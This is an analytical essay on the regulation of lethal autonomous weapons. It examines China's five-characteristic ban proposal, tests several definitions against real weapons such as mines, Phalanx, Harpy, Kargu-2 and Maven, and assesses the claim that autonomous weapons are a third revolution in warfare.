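China proposed in 2022 that governments consider a legal instrument to prohibit systems "with all of the five characteristics". A system must therefore have all five to fall under the prohibition. If each characteristic is either present or absent, only one of the 32 possible combinations counts as unacceptable.

One hypothetical example is an armed drone that lands on a charging station between flights. A soldier switches it on and does nothing more. It shoots at anything warm that moves, whether soldiers, refugees or cattle, in any place and at any hour. It learns as it flies, and after some weeks it starts shooting into heated houses, which its designers never foresaw. But it accepts one radio command, which makes it land and lock its gun.

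A drone that is lethal, autonomous, indiscriminate and evolving is not "unacceptable" in China's sense if a soldier can switch it off, even if the soldier never does.

Suppose the manufacturer removes the drone's off switch and freezes its software. Nobody can stop the drone now, and it still shoots at everything warm. It still falls outside China's definition because it can no longer learn, and learning is one of the five required characteristics.

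| Characteristic | Drone with an off switch | Drone with frozen software |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | yes | yes |
| Autonomy | yes | yes |
| Impossibility of termination | no | yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | yes | yes |
| Evolution | yes | no |
| "Unacceptable" | no | no |

One could object that the first drone is not fully autonomous either, since an off switch is a form of human control. But if autonomy requires that nobody can intervene, then every autonomous weapon is impossible to terminate, and the separate item on termination is redundant. Impossibility of termination adds a requirement only if a weapon still counts as autonomous when people could intervene but don't.

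China also wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable systems "should include but not limited to" the five. In most legal lists, such a phrase widens the scope. If this list is cumulative, the phrase would narrow it, because a weapon would have to meet any added characteristic as well as the five, and fewer weapons would qualify.

China's statement that weapons with all five characteristics are clearly dangerous does not strictly imply that weapons with four are fine. China may have meant the five together to mark the obvious case, leaving the others for later talks. But it has had years to clarify this, and Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the cumulative threshold stayed unchanged in China's contributions through the GGE sessions of 2025.

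### The acceptable systems

The systems China calls "acceptable" may have a high degree of autonomy but "are always under human control". China says this means that people can use them in a secure, reliable and manageable way, suspend them at any time, and comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

Taken seriously, these conditions are demanding, and few governments have asked for as much in Geneva. "At any time" rules out a munition that stops accepting commands after ten minutes, as well as a loitering munition with no abort command.

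However, China proposed no international rules to enforce the conditions. It supports "tiered and categorized regulation", but would let each country choose measures to suit its national situation. Governments would exchange experience through case studies and scenario workshops, and would train the people who develop and use the weapons. China justified this approach by arguing that autonomy in some parts of an attack need not have indiscriminate effects, and that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence.

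Some weapons also fall into neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable class, although China presents the two as a complete division. The hypothetical drone with an off switch is not unacceptable, because people can stop it, but it is not acceptable either, because it cannot distinguish a soldier from a refugee. The version without the switch fails the conditions for acceptable systems even more clearly. A state that built either drone would violate existing IHL by using it, but it would not violate the new ban.

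This gap matters more than the extreme weapon that has all five of China's characteristics, because most of the autonomous weapons that governments argue about have only some of them. For these weapons, the 2022 paper contains no rules beyond those each country chooses to adopt.

### A ban on weapons that nobody would build

The most common criticism is that no weapon belongs to the banned class or ever will. Commanders want weapons that hit the enemy, and a machine that kills regardless of target would kill their own troops too. If it also changed its behaviour unpredictably and could not be stopped, it would endanger its owner more than anyone else. The characteristics also conflict with each other. A weapon that attacks everything has little to learn about choosing targets, and an army that pays for a learning weapon presumably wants it to become more selective. An academic article excerpted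 in *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls the 2018 list "somewhat narrow", which understates how narrow it is.

Kania argues that banning such a narrow class of weapons could be symbolic while implicitly legitimising all others, including highly autonomous weapons with a failsafe that shuts them down if they malfunction. She also found that the Chinese military's 2011 dictionary defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" far more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The entry does not mention termination or evolution, so the military could describe the weapons it wanted without the conditions that Chinese diplomats later attached.

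Mako also raises a problem with responsibility. IHL requires commanders to answer for unlawful attacks, but if a weapon falls outside the ban because a person had some "appropriate" involvement, that person may have had too little influence over the strike to be blamed fairly. China must review new weapons under Article 36, but it publishes very little about its reviews. Mako notes that the same is largely true of other major powers.

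China may have proposed the list in good faith, even though it would not have to give up anything it wants. Kania herself thought it unlikely that the Chinese military would release fully autonomous weapons onto the battlefield, because it values centralised control and hesitates to give even human subordinates much freedom. Such an army has its own reasons to fear a weapon it cannot stop, so the list may express a real worry.

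The best defence of the list is that major military powers may accept only a narrow ban. China's model was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not rangefinders or other military lasers. Broader proposals have had little success under the consensus rule. Mako describes a 2023 draft from Argentina, the Philippines, Nigeria and other states that would have banned systems incapable of complying with international humanitarian law, but it made no progress.

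The American and Russian record gives this defence only partial support. Both countries voted against a UN resolution on LAWS in November 2025 that 156 states backed. A year later, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the United States was expected to oppose even opening negotiations on a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Edwards that only about a dozen states, including Israel and Russia, were against such a treaty. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) reported that opposition from the United States and Russia watered down the agreement that the CCW conference then reached. If these governments object to any binding treaty, a narrower ban may not win them over. But the United States also objects to the wording of specific rules. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026) recounts that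 in March 2026 the US delegation refused the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care". A ban on machines that nobody controls at all would demand less of the United States than a duty to keep control.

Another merit of the list is that it names features that are wrong in any weapon. Hardly anyone would defend a weapon for being indiscriminate, unstoppable or unpredictable. The problem is that China's version bans only weapons with all five characteristics. Lethality and autonomy could instead define the class of weapons under discussion, and any one of the other three characteristics could be enough for a ban. Each of those three can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. This version would prohibit seven of them, while China's prohibits one. It would ban both of the invented drones.

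Edwards reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. His wording largely overlaps with "evolution" and "impossibility of termination", but his ban would not require a weapon to have all of China's other characteristics as well. He also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, a criterion that is not on China's list.

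If impossibility of termination were enough by itself to ban a weapon, the ban would be much harder to agree on, and not only because of American and Russian objections. It would cover autonomous weapons already in service that have no abort command, and governments would have to decide whether a weapon also qualifies when its radio is broken or jammed.

### China's position in late 2026

China published a white paper and a working paper on 27 November 2025. The white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), has a section on military AI that calls for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control and for people to take ultimate responsibility. China's *Working paper* (2025), written for a meeting of the CCW parties, describes the CCW as the most appropriate forum for LAWS and calls for "substantive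 progress as soon as possible". The five characteristics do not appear in the working paper or in the white paper's section on military AI.

The absence of the five characteristics from both documents is weak evidence that China has changed its mind, because the documents cover arms control generally and treat autonomous weapons briefly. According to the document list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, China submitted no working paper to the GGE's 2026 sessions, so it has not formally replaced the 2022 text. The demand that all weapons be under human control resembles the condition for acceptable systems, and China also made that demand in 2022.

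China's position on a treaty is between that of the campaigners and that of the United States and Russia. In October 2025 it told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", meaning after governments agree on what LAWS are and which of them the rules should cover. The following month it abstained on the resolution that the United States and Russia voted against. The Lieber Institute article treats this position as comfortable, because China can support a treaty in principle while the condition for negotiating one remains unmet.

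That condition became harder to invoke in September 2026, when China did not block the GGE's report and so accepted the characterization in its paragraph 25. That characterization does not require a weapon to be impossible to terminate, indiscriminate or capable of evolving. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 states accepted the report.

China's agreement to paragraph 25 would have contradicted its 2018 position, which used all five characteristics to define LAWS. It is consistent with the 2022 version, because paragraph 25 can describe the whole class of autonomous weapons while the five characteristics identify the few that China would ban. Agreeing to this wide description does not commit China to a wider prohibition.

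## Borderline weapons tested against the definitions

Armed forces already own weapons that paragraph 25, Directive 3000.09 and China's five characteristics classify differently. The table applies all three definitions to seven weapons. For China, it counts how many of the five characteristics each weapon has, because the ban that China proposed in 2022 covers only weapons with all five.

| Weapon | Who fixed the target, and when | Can anyone still intervene? | Directive 3000.09 | Paragraph 25 | China's characteristics |
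|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure land mine | Nobody; the soldier who laid it fixed a place and a weight | Only by clearing it by hand | Excluded by name | Probably outside | 4 at most |
| Naval mine that classifies ships | The mine, when a ship passes | Usually not | Excluded by name | Probably inside | 3 |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | The gun's computer, seconds before firing | Yes, the ship's crew | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Inside | 2 |
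| Fire-and-forget missile | A person, before launch | No | Semi-autonomous | Outside | 2 or 3 |
| Harpy | The drone, in flight | No | Autonomous | Inside | 3 |
| Drone that finishes its dive after a lost link | A person, before the link failed | Not after the link fails | Semi-autonomous | Outside, if it cannot switch targets | 2 |
| Targeting software such as Maven | A person, who approves what the software proposes | Yes, until someone fires | Semi-autonomous at most | Outside while a person approves each target | 0 |

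The American and GGE definitions depend mainly on who chose the target, and whether anyone can still intervene has little effect on the result. The land mine, the missile and the Harpy all lack an abort command, yet the American directive excludes the mine and classifies the missile as semi-autonomous and the Harpy as autonomous. The Phalanx is still an autonomous weapon even though its crew can stop it. China's definition does count the lack of an abort command, but only as one of five conditions.

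### Mines

A soldier who lays a pressure mine decides where it goes and how much weight will set it off, but cannot know who will step on it, possibly years later. Nobody can prevent the explosion remotely, although engineers can clear the mine and some types deactivate themselves after a set time.

A simple mine probably falls outside paragraph 25, which requires a system to be capable of both identifying and selecting. No human chose the victim, but it is a stretch to say that the mine did, because selecting suggests picking one object out of several and a pressure plate reacts to whatever presses it. The plate also does not recognise anything as a soldier or a lorry. One could argue that a plate that ignores anything under a hundred kilogrammes performs a crude form of identification, since it sorts vehicles from pedestrians, but the same argument would count a tripwire as identifying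 people by their height.

Many naval mines are more capable and can sense a ship's sound, its magnetic field or the pressure wave it makes. The US Navy's CAPTOR, a Cold War mine moored in deep water, held a homing torpedo and released it when the mine's sensors classed a passing sound as a submarine. This is close to what a Harpy does with radars, except that the mine stays in one place. Paragraph 25 seems to cover CAPTOR.

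The U.S. Department of Defense excludes every mine from the directive, whether a footstep sets it off or a computer classifies its targets. This is convenient because other rules govern mines, but it makes the directive's coverage depend on what the Navy calls a weapon. A new CAPTOR mine would not need the senior approval required for a loitering munition that waited over the same stretch of sea for the same class of target.

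Under China's list, the land mine comes closer to a ban than any other weapon in the table, because the only listed feature it lacks is the ability to learn. It is lethal, it works without human involvement once armed, and the people who laid it cannot terminate it remotely. It also kills farmers as readily as soldiers, so it arguably meets the test of killing regardless of target.

### A gun that defends a ship

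The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles at close range. SIPRI used it in 2017 as an example of short-range air defence. In automatic mode, the crew switches the gun on, and its computer then searches for incoming objects, decides which are threats and fires. The computer selects the target using criteria that the people on board set, perhaps hours earlier.

The directive exempts supervised defences like this one from senior review only against attacks that are "time-critical" or that come in overwhelming numbers. To qualify, the gun must also target materiel, meaning equipment and not people. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 edition allowed supervised weapons to select targets for local defence "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Under either wording, the gun could still hit people, because a crewed aircraft is materiel too.

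Paragraph 25 covers the Phalanx, a gun that shoots at missiles, even though a missile has no crew and a successful shot normally kills nobody. The gun can also kill a pilot, and under subparagraph (b) it stays in the category even when it destroys only missiles.

The Phalanx gun falls under paragraph 25, but that does not ban it, and few governments want a ban. The label is therefore a poor guide to whether a weapon is objectionable. China's scheme fits the Phalanx better. The gun is lethal and can work without intervention, but it lacks the scheme's other three characteristics. If its crew can suspend it at any time, it also meets one of China's main conditions for an "acceptable" system.

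### A missile with a target that a person chose

Nobody can recall a typical fire-and-forget missile once a pilot has fired it. It is still not an autonomous weapon under either the directive or paragraph 25, because a person chose the target.

The directive applies its definition a little loosely to cover missiles that lock on only after launch, because it relies on the crew's tactics to keep other vehicles out of the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area the seeker can see when it switches on. Suppose a crew fires at a tank two minutes' flight away, and the tank drives off at 40 kilometres per hour. It can be 1.3 kilometres away when the seeker switches on. If the basket is a kilometre across and centred on the tank's old position, the tank has left it, and the missile may find and hit a different vehicle there, even though the crew selected a target as the definition requires.

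In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the GGE, the United States imagined a missile that can recognise enemy tanks by itself. If an operator identifies a particular tank and fires the missile at it, the missile is a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator instead sends the same missile to loiter over an area and find a tank, it could be an autonomous weapon. The US delegation used this example to ask whether concerns about autonomous weapons are about a type of weapon or about how people use it.

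The missile example shows that how a weapon is used matters a great deal. The type of weapon also matters, because an army cannot misuse a capability that its missiles lack. For example, an older missile that homes only on the spot a pilot marks with a laser cannot search for tanks.

According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, New Zealand wanted governments to read the exclusion in paragraph 25 narrowly and not to treat the excluded systems as exempt from "otherwise relevant safeguards". This caution is sensible because a missile outside the category can still reach a targeted tank after a bus has stopped beside it.

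The missile has two or three of the characteristics on China's list. It is lethal, and nobody can terminate it. It also works alone after launch, but if the pilot's choice of target a moment earlier is part of the "entire process of executing a task", the missile lacks autonomy in China's sense. The ban would not cover it either way, because it is neither indiscriminate nor able to learn.

### A drone that loses its link during the dive

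Most drones in Ukraine depend on a radio or cable connection to a pilot. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts that connection, most of them become "scrap that falls out of the sky or drifts off course", according to CSIS. One remedy is software that can finish the attack. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video feed, the software keeps it centred in the camera's view, and the drone continues its dive even if the video stops reaching the pilot.

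The directive treats this as terminal guidance towards a target that an operator has selected, so the drone remains semi-autonomous. Paragraph 25 excludes it for much the same reason. The pilot can no longer abort the attack once the link is lost, but a human, not the machine, still chose the target.

The result changes if the drone can pick a new target. Suppose smoke hides the marked lorry and the software searches for the nearest object that looks like a lorry. A person chose the original target but had no part in choosing the replacement. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that a system that lost its link would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 edition does not repeat this clause.

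The omission may matter less than it seems, because a drone designed to choose new targets after losing its link would not count as semi-autonomous under the 2023 glossary either, and would need senior review. However, the old clause set out what engineers had to prevent the drone from doing, while the glossary only gives officials a way to classify it. If the software switches to another lorry by mistake, the result would be an "unintended engagement" under the 2023 edition, and the drone would keep its classification.

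When a drone dives on a lorry after its link has failed, an observer on the ground could not tell whether it is hitting the lorry that the pilot marked, a similar lorry nearby, or one that the drone had been free to choose from the start.

### Software that proposes targets

Maven Smart System is American software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find targets. According to CSIS, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a program of record in March 2026, which gives it a permanent place in the Pentagon's plans. The Marine Corps and the Army hold contracts for it. CSIS says the system was built for intelligence and targeting, not for directing thousands of drones in real time.

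Software that only proposes targets is not an autonomous weapon under any of the three definitions. It has no warhead, and a person has to approve a target before anyone attacks it. The directive applies only to weapon systems. If the software is part of one, the directive lists "cuing potential targets to operators" and ranking selected targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do.

The case is harder when the software is combined with weapons that need no further guidance. Suppose the software lists 300 vehicles, an officer approves the whole list at once, and crews fire a missile at each vehicle. Each missile is semi-autonomous because it flies to a target that a human approved. But the directive defines target selection as the *identification* of a target for engagement, and here the software identified the targets. Under the Chair's understanding of paragraph 25, in the United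 Nations transcript of 4 September, the personnel must "have themselves determined" a group of targets. An officer who approved the list without opening any of its entries determined the group in a largely formal sense.

Neither text sets a minimum amount of attention that the officer must give to each approval. On an ordinary reading, approval counts as selection, so the combination of software and missiles stays outside both definitions. CSIS expects that software will soon select and engage targets without a human in the loop. If an army removed the officer's approval, the same software and missiles would together meet the definition in paragraph 25.

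### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. It became the best-known supposed example of a machine hunting people after the UN Panel of Experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported on it in March 2021. The Panel described fighting in 2020 in which the Tripoli government's forces, backed by Turkey, drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar.

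The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an entry in its casebook on IHL, reproduces the passage. The Panel wrote that convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or" by lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

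In late May the passage reached the general press. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) was more careful in its text than in its headline, reporting that it was unclear whether the attack had killed any soldiers, though the UN experts implied it probably had. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, was also more careful than the headline, saying that such an event would be "a new chapter in autonomous weapons".

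The main difficulty is the word "or", because the Panel's sentence would still be true if remotely piloted aircraft had carried out every strike on the convoys. "Remotely engaged" also fits a pilot at a distance better than a drone acting alone. A later paragraph, which the ICRC's casebook quotes through an article in The Verge, says that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" under harassment from both kinds of weapon, but it does not attribute a death to either. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) accordingly described the episode as a "possible use" of autonomous weapons.

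The sentence about programming describes only what the drones could do, and a weapon that needs no data link does not necessarily choose its own target. A fire-and-forget missile needs no link, and neither does a drone finishing its dive on a lorry that its pilot marked. The Verge noted that people can fly the Kargu-2 by hand or let it steer itself by machine vision. Only the word "find" suggests that the drones searched for targets, and the passage does not say that any drone did so in a particular attack.

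Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM, the manufacturer of the Kargu-2, denied that the drone could strike autonomously. STM had an obvious interest in saying so after a UN report had connected its product with killer robots. The denial is still evidence, though weak, because arms companies sometimes describe their weapons as autonomous, as IAI does when it advertises the Harpy as fully autonomous.

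The Panel's report is an official source, which lends weight to its finding that these drones were present and to its description of their programming. The press coverage added some expert comment but no independent account of a strike. The manufacturer's claim about what the drone can do contradicts the Panel's. A Kargu-2 may have selected and attacked people in Libya in 2020, but nobody has established that one did. The strikes are in the same category as those of the drone that loses its link if a pilot chose each target, or as the Harpy's if the drones searched for their own. The Harpy attacks radars, whereas the targets in Libya were convoys and soldiers.

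### Ukraine and Russia

Both sides in the war in Ukraine use AI in their drones, but most of what CSIS describes leaves the choice of target to people. For both sides, a typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. In Ukraine, automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine. Target recognition software can mark a vehicle on the pilot's screen and let the pilot choose the target.

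The V2U, a Russian attack drone, is the best candidate for a weapon that selects its own targets. CSIS calls it "fully autonomous" and says Russia has come closer than anyone to a drone that can carry out a mission from a general goal. Paragraph 25 sets a much lower standard. A V2U that flew a route its crew had programmed, then picked out a vehicle and dived on it, would not meet CSIS's standard but would still be a lethal autonomous weapon system under paragraph 25.

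CSIS also says that Russia is learning from "every engagement" of its fully autonomous systems, which implies that they have been used in combat. But it describes no individual strike in which a V2U chose the target. Its account is the judgment of a think tank that wants the United States to move faster on autonomy, not an official finding or a manufacturer's claim. It deserves about as much weight as careful journalism that names no specific incident.

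Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control was important for complying with international humanitarian law and that each state should decide what form it takes, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate also said that lethal autonomous weapons systems had great advantages and could reduce harm in war. These statements are evidence of Russia's policy, but they do not show how the V2U works.

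News agencies make broader claims. AFP, in an article that The Express Tribune carried in September 2026, wrote that countries are already using weapons *capable* of selecting targets and using force against them. This journalistic evidence is easy to believe, because every ship with a Phalanx and every army with a Harpy has such a weapon, but it doesn't establish that a machine chose the target in any particular attack. Activists whose reports ABC News cited in November come closer to claiming that, but they are campaigning for a ban, and ABC made clear that the reports came from campaigners.

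None of these accounts confirms a particular strike in 2025 or 2026 in which the machine itself chose the target. Engineers who examine a captured drone with its software intact may be able to show that it can select targets, which is enough to place it under paragraph 25. They would also need its flight log or testimony from a member of its crew to show that it did so in a given attack.

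## Why they are called a third revolution in warfare

On 28 July 2015, at the opening of an international AI conference, AI and robotics researchers released the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which now has more than 34,000 signatures. The letter states that autonomous weapons "have been described as the third revolution in warfare ...", but does not name anyone who described them that way. It covers machines such as armed quadcopters that search for people who meet set criteria, and explicitly excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones.

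### Where the comparison came from

Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, had used very similar words two years earlier. Heyns (2013) wrote in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that others had called robotics the next great change in warfare, "on par with the introduction of gunpowder and nuclear bombs". His footnote cites *Wired for War*, a 2009 book by P.W. Singer, then an analyst at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

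Singer's book was about robots in general. American Scientist (2009) quoted its premise that robotics is "the most important weapons development since the atomic bomb". In *Wired for War*, a talk about the book, Singer (2009) compared the change to the start of the atomic age and thought it might be even bigger. He argued that earlier revolutions produced weapons that reached further, fired faster or made a larger explosion, while robots also change who does the fighting. His evidence was the 5,300 drones and 12,000 ground robots that the US military then owned. He said armed autonomous systems were still to come.

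Singer did not count robotics as the third revolution either. In an interview for Writer Interviews' *P.W. Singer* (2010), he listed the longbow, gunpowder, the atomic bomb, robotics and the computer. Brookings' *War of the Machines* compared military robots with "gunpowder or the airplane".

The 2015 signatories may have taken the comparison from Heyns, Singer or someone who had read them. By the time it reached their letter, it now applied only to weapons that choose their own targets, and gunpowder and nuclear arms had become the only two earlier revolutions rather than two examples of great changes.

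### From "described as" to "is"

In August 2017, company founders wrote to the parties to the CCW, whose Group of Governmental Experts was about to start work. IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* counted 116 founders from 26 countries. They included Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), they warned that lethal autonomous weapons "threaten to become the third revolution in warfare". They did not name the first two, gunpowder and nuclear arms, presumably because they expected readers to know them by then.

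The founders' two reasons were that wars could grow larger than ever and move faster than people can comprehend. In their letter, they asked governments only to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017) reports that the press release went further and called for an international ban on using the weapons.

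Four years later Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had once run Google's business in China, made the same claim without the qualification. In *The Third Revolution in Warfare*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Lee (2021) wrote that "autonomous weaponry is the third revolution in warfare, following gunpowder and nuclear arms". He gave the Harpy as an example already in use, but spent more time on an example from the short film *Slaughterbots*, bird-sized drones that hunt a particular person. He thought an experienced hobbyist could build one for less than $1,000.

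These three versions need different evidence. "Have been described as" is true once anybody has made the comparison, and Singer had made a similar one. "Threaten to become" is a forecast. "Is" means that warfare has already changed. Lee's essay supports the forecast better than this last claim, because most of it is about what such drones could do. He cites one attack, a 2018 attempt to kill Venezuela's president with a drone, but gives no evidence that the drone found its target by itself.

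Some sources treat the claim more cautiously than Lee. *Military and killer robots*, a page by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, says only that the weapons are "often described as" a third revolution. Robert (2021), in *Automation, the third revolution in warfare*, attributes the view to "some experts", though his title states it as a fact. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy and AI, told the Carnegie Council (2021) that strategic studies always has a revolution under way, since "people have always got a book to sell or a career to make".

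### What historians mean by a military revolution

The historian Michael Roberts coined the term "military revolution" in 1956, according to the Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare*. He applied it to Europe between about 1560 and 1660, when armies learned to fight in drilled lines of musketeers. In his account, the new tactics required larger, permanent armies, and rulers built stronger states to pay for them. Geoffrey Parker later emphasized fortresses. Cannon had made medieval walls useless, so engineers built low, thick walls with projecting bastions. An army might need months or years to take a town that had them. Parker also argued that military innovation helps explain how Europeans came to dominate much of the world between 1500 and 1800. Roberts and Parker disagreed about dates and causes, but both described a change in states and societies as well as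 in armies.

MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray made that breadth part of the definition in 2001. They held that a military revolution transforms states and societies, while a change confined to armed forces is only a "revolution in military affairs". They counted five military revolutions in the West since about 1618, and gunpowder was not among them. The five were the creation of the modern state and its armies, the French Revolution, the Industrial Revolution, the First World War (which combined the previous three), and nuclear weapons with ballistic missiles.

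Andrew Krepinevich, an American defence analyst, used a more military definition in 1994, in The National Interest's *Cavalry to Computer*. He required four elements:

- new technology
- new military systems that use it
- new ways of fighting
- new organisations

These elements produce a dramatic gain in military effectiveness, often tenfold or more, but only when all of them are present. His clearest example is the fall of France in 1940. British and French armoured forces were about as large and as good as Germany's, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios. Germany won in six weeks because it had worked out how to use armour, aircraft and radios together and had built units to do so.

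Krepinevich applied the same test to the 1991 Gulf War and concluded that it had not been a revolution, although many people were calling it one. American forces had introduced no major new type of unit and had not dramatically changed their doctrine. They had dropped about 9,000 laser-guided bombs, roughly as many as in their 1972 air campaign in Southeast Asia. He thought a revolution was still in its early stages.

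### Ten revolutions or two

Krepinevich counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century.

| Revolution | Period | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | 14th century | Archers and pikemen defeated heavy cavalry |
| Artillery | From the 1420s | Cannon broke down city walls |
| Sail and shot | 1490s to 1650 | Sailing ships with heavy guns replaced galleys |
| Fortress | 16th century | New walls withstood cannon |
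| Gunpowder | 1550s to 1630s | Lines of musketeers replaced squares of pikemen |
| Napoleonic | 1790s to 1815 | Mass conscription produced far larger armies |
| Land warfare | Mid-19th century | Railways, the telegraph and rifled guns |
| Naval | 1840s to 1906 | Steel hulls, turbines and long-range guns |
| Interwar | 1918 to 1940 | Tanks, aircraft and radio, used together |
| Nuclear | From 1945 | Nuclear warheads, later carried by missiles |

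The single gunpowder revolution in the 2015 letter corresponds to at least three in this table, those of cannon, naval guns and muskets. The fortress revolution was a response to cannon. These changes were slow. Roger Bacon's recipe for gunpowder dates from 1267, cannon became common on European battlefields some sixty years later, and almost another century passed before they began to decide sieges. The Dutch worked out how to keep up continuous musket fire only in the 1590s. By contrast, nuclear warheads, the missiles to carry them and the forces to operate them took about fifteen years.

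One reason to single out gunpowder and nuclear arms is that each is a single, well-known invention. Brookings' *Beware the RMAnia* distinguishes military revolutions that came from one technology, such as gunpowder or nuclear weapons, from those that came from a change in how the state organised itself for war, as under Napoleon. Others came from linking existing technologies, as German armoured forces and American aircraft carriers did. Autonomous weapons also look like a single technology, so it is natural to list them with gunpowder and nuclear arms. But Brookings puts the crossbow in the same group, which suggests that being a single invention is not enough to give a weapon the same standing. Gunpowder and nuclear weapons also each introduced a new source of destructive energy, whereas autonomous weapons carry ordinary explosives.

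Calling autonomous weapons the third revolution in warfare leaves out conscription, railways, the telegraph, the machine gun, the tank, the aircraft and the submarine. It makes them seem like a kind of change that has happened only twice before, much rarer than they would seem on a longer list. Krepinevich lists ten revolutions in about six centuries, or one every sixty years on average. Autonomous weapons would still matter a great deal as the eleventh, but few people would write to the United Nations about a change that happens once in a lifetime.

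Historians have not agreed on a single list of revolutions in warfare. Max Boot, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Race for Military Dominance*, named gunpowder, the two industrial revolutions and the information age, with no separate nuclear revolution. Knox and Murray had included nuclear weapons and omitted gunpowder. Murray's own count also varied, as he elsewhere described four great revolutions, the first lasting more than four centuries.

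### Revolution and evolution

Some writers think "revolution" is the wrong word for most military change. *Signs of a Revolution*, a 1995 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, objected that the word "implies a suddenness that isn't there". Most of the great changes came gradually, and the atomic bomb was the exception.

Krepinevich had already answered this objection by comparing military change to water, which cools for a long time and then freezes at one temperature. Small advances likewise add up until the old ideas about fighting stop working. The change is a revolution because armed forces recognise, over a fairly short period, that they have to reorganise. Leonard's *Inevitable Evolutions* borrowed a similar picture from biology, in which long periods of stability end in bursts of change. In the Writer Interviews piece, Singer described a constant evolution in which each new weapon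 soon meets a better one, and reserved "revolution" for changes that raise new questions about right and wrong as well as about what is possible.

The history of autonomous weapons is easy to tell as an evolution, from the homing torpedo through the Harpy to machine learning. Lee wrote of an "evolution from land mines to guided missiles", which he regarded as only a prelude. Krepinevich allows for a long prelude, but in his view anyone who claims a revolution must say at what point the old ways of fighting stop working, which neither open letter does.

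Krepinevich thought a military revolution could be recognised without a war to confirm it. Navies accepted the change from sail to steel without a major war, and armed forces everywhere recognised the significance of nuclear weapons without fighting a nuclear war. On his view, autonomous weapons could therefore amount to a revolution before two armies had fought each other with them.

### The argument in five premises

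The case for a third revolution can be put together from these texts as follows.

1. With autonomous weapons, an armed force can grow without a matching growth in its number of soldiers.
2. Fighting becomes faster than people can follow.
3. The weapons are cheap and need no rare materials, so they spread.
4. The decision to kill passes from people to machines.
5. Changes of this size match those that gunpowder and nuclear arms brought.

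If all five premises are true, autonomous weapons are the third revolution in warfare, or will be once the changes have happened. Lee comes closest to making the whole argument, but he asserts the fifth premise without defending it.

The first premise is only that the number of weapons can grow much faster than the number of people involved. A typical strike by one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, according to the CSIS paper on autonomy, so 10,000 such strikes at the same moment would need 30,000 to 60,000 people. Lee imagines a swarm of 10,000 autonomous drones that costs $10 million, or $1,000 each. People would still have to build, arm and launch them.

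Speed can mean the speed of a single exchange of fire or that of a whole war. Heyns was writing about single exchanges when he warned that robots often decide in nanoseconds, so a supervisor who can override them may in practice be out of the loop. The founders' letter of 2017 and Lee's essay are about the speed of a whole war. Lee fears attacks and counterattacks that escalate too quickly for governments to control, possibly to nuclear war. The case for a third revolution depends on this larger claim, since guns that shoot down missiles have long reacted faster than their crews and nobody calls them a third revolution. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that war might come to move too fast for humans to manage, but that this could take several decades.

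The 2015 signatories predicted that autonomous weapons would be cheap and become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They expected every significant military power to mass-produce them, and terrorists and warlords to buy them on the black market. The first could happen without the second. Singer had made a similar point about cost in 2009, when he said that a drone much like one the US Army used could be built at home for about $1,000, whereas an atomic bomb needs a huge industry. That was an unarmed reconnaissance drone, so $1,000 is not an estimate of what a weapon that finds and kills a person would cost.

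This third premise describes a difference from nuclear weapons that is central to Lee's case. He argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first can expect to be destroyed in return. Deterrence would fail against autonomous weapons if nobody could trace the attack. The weapons might then be as important as nuclear arms for nearly the opposite reason, because many could use them and few would fear retaliation.

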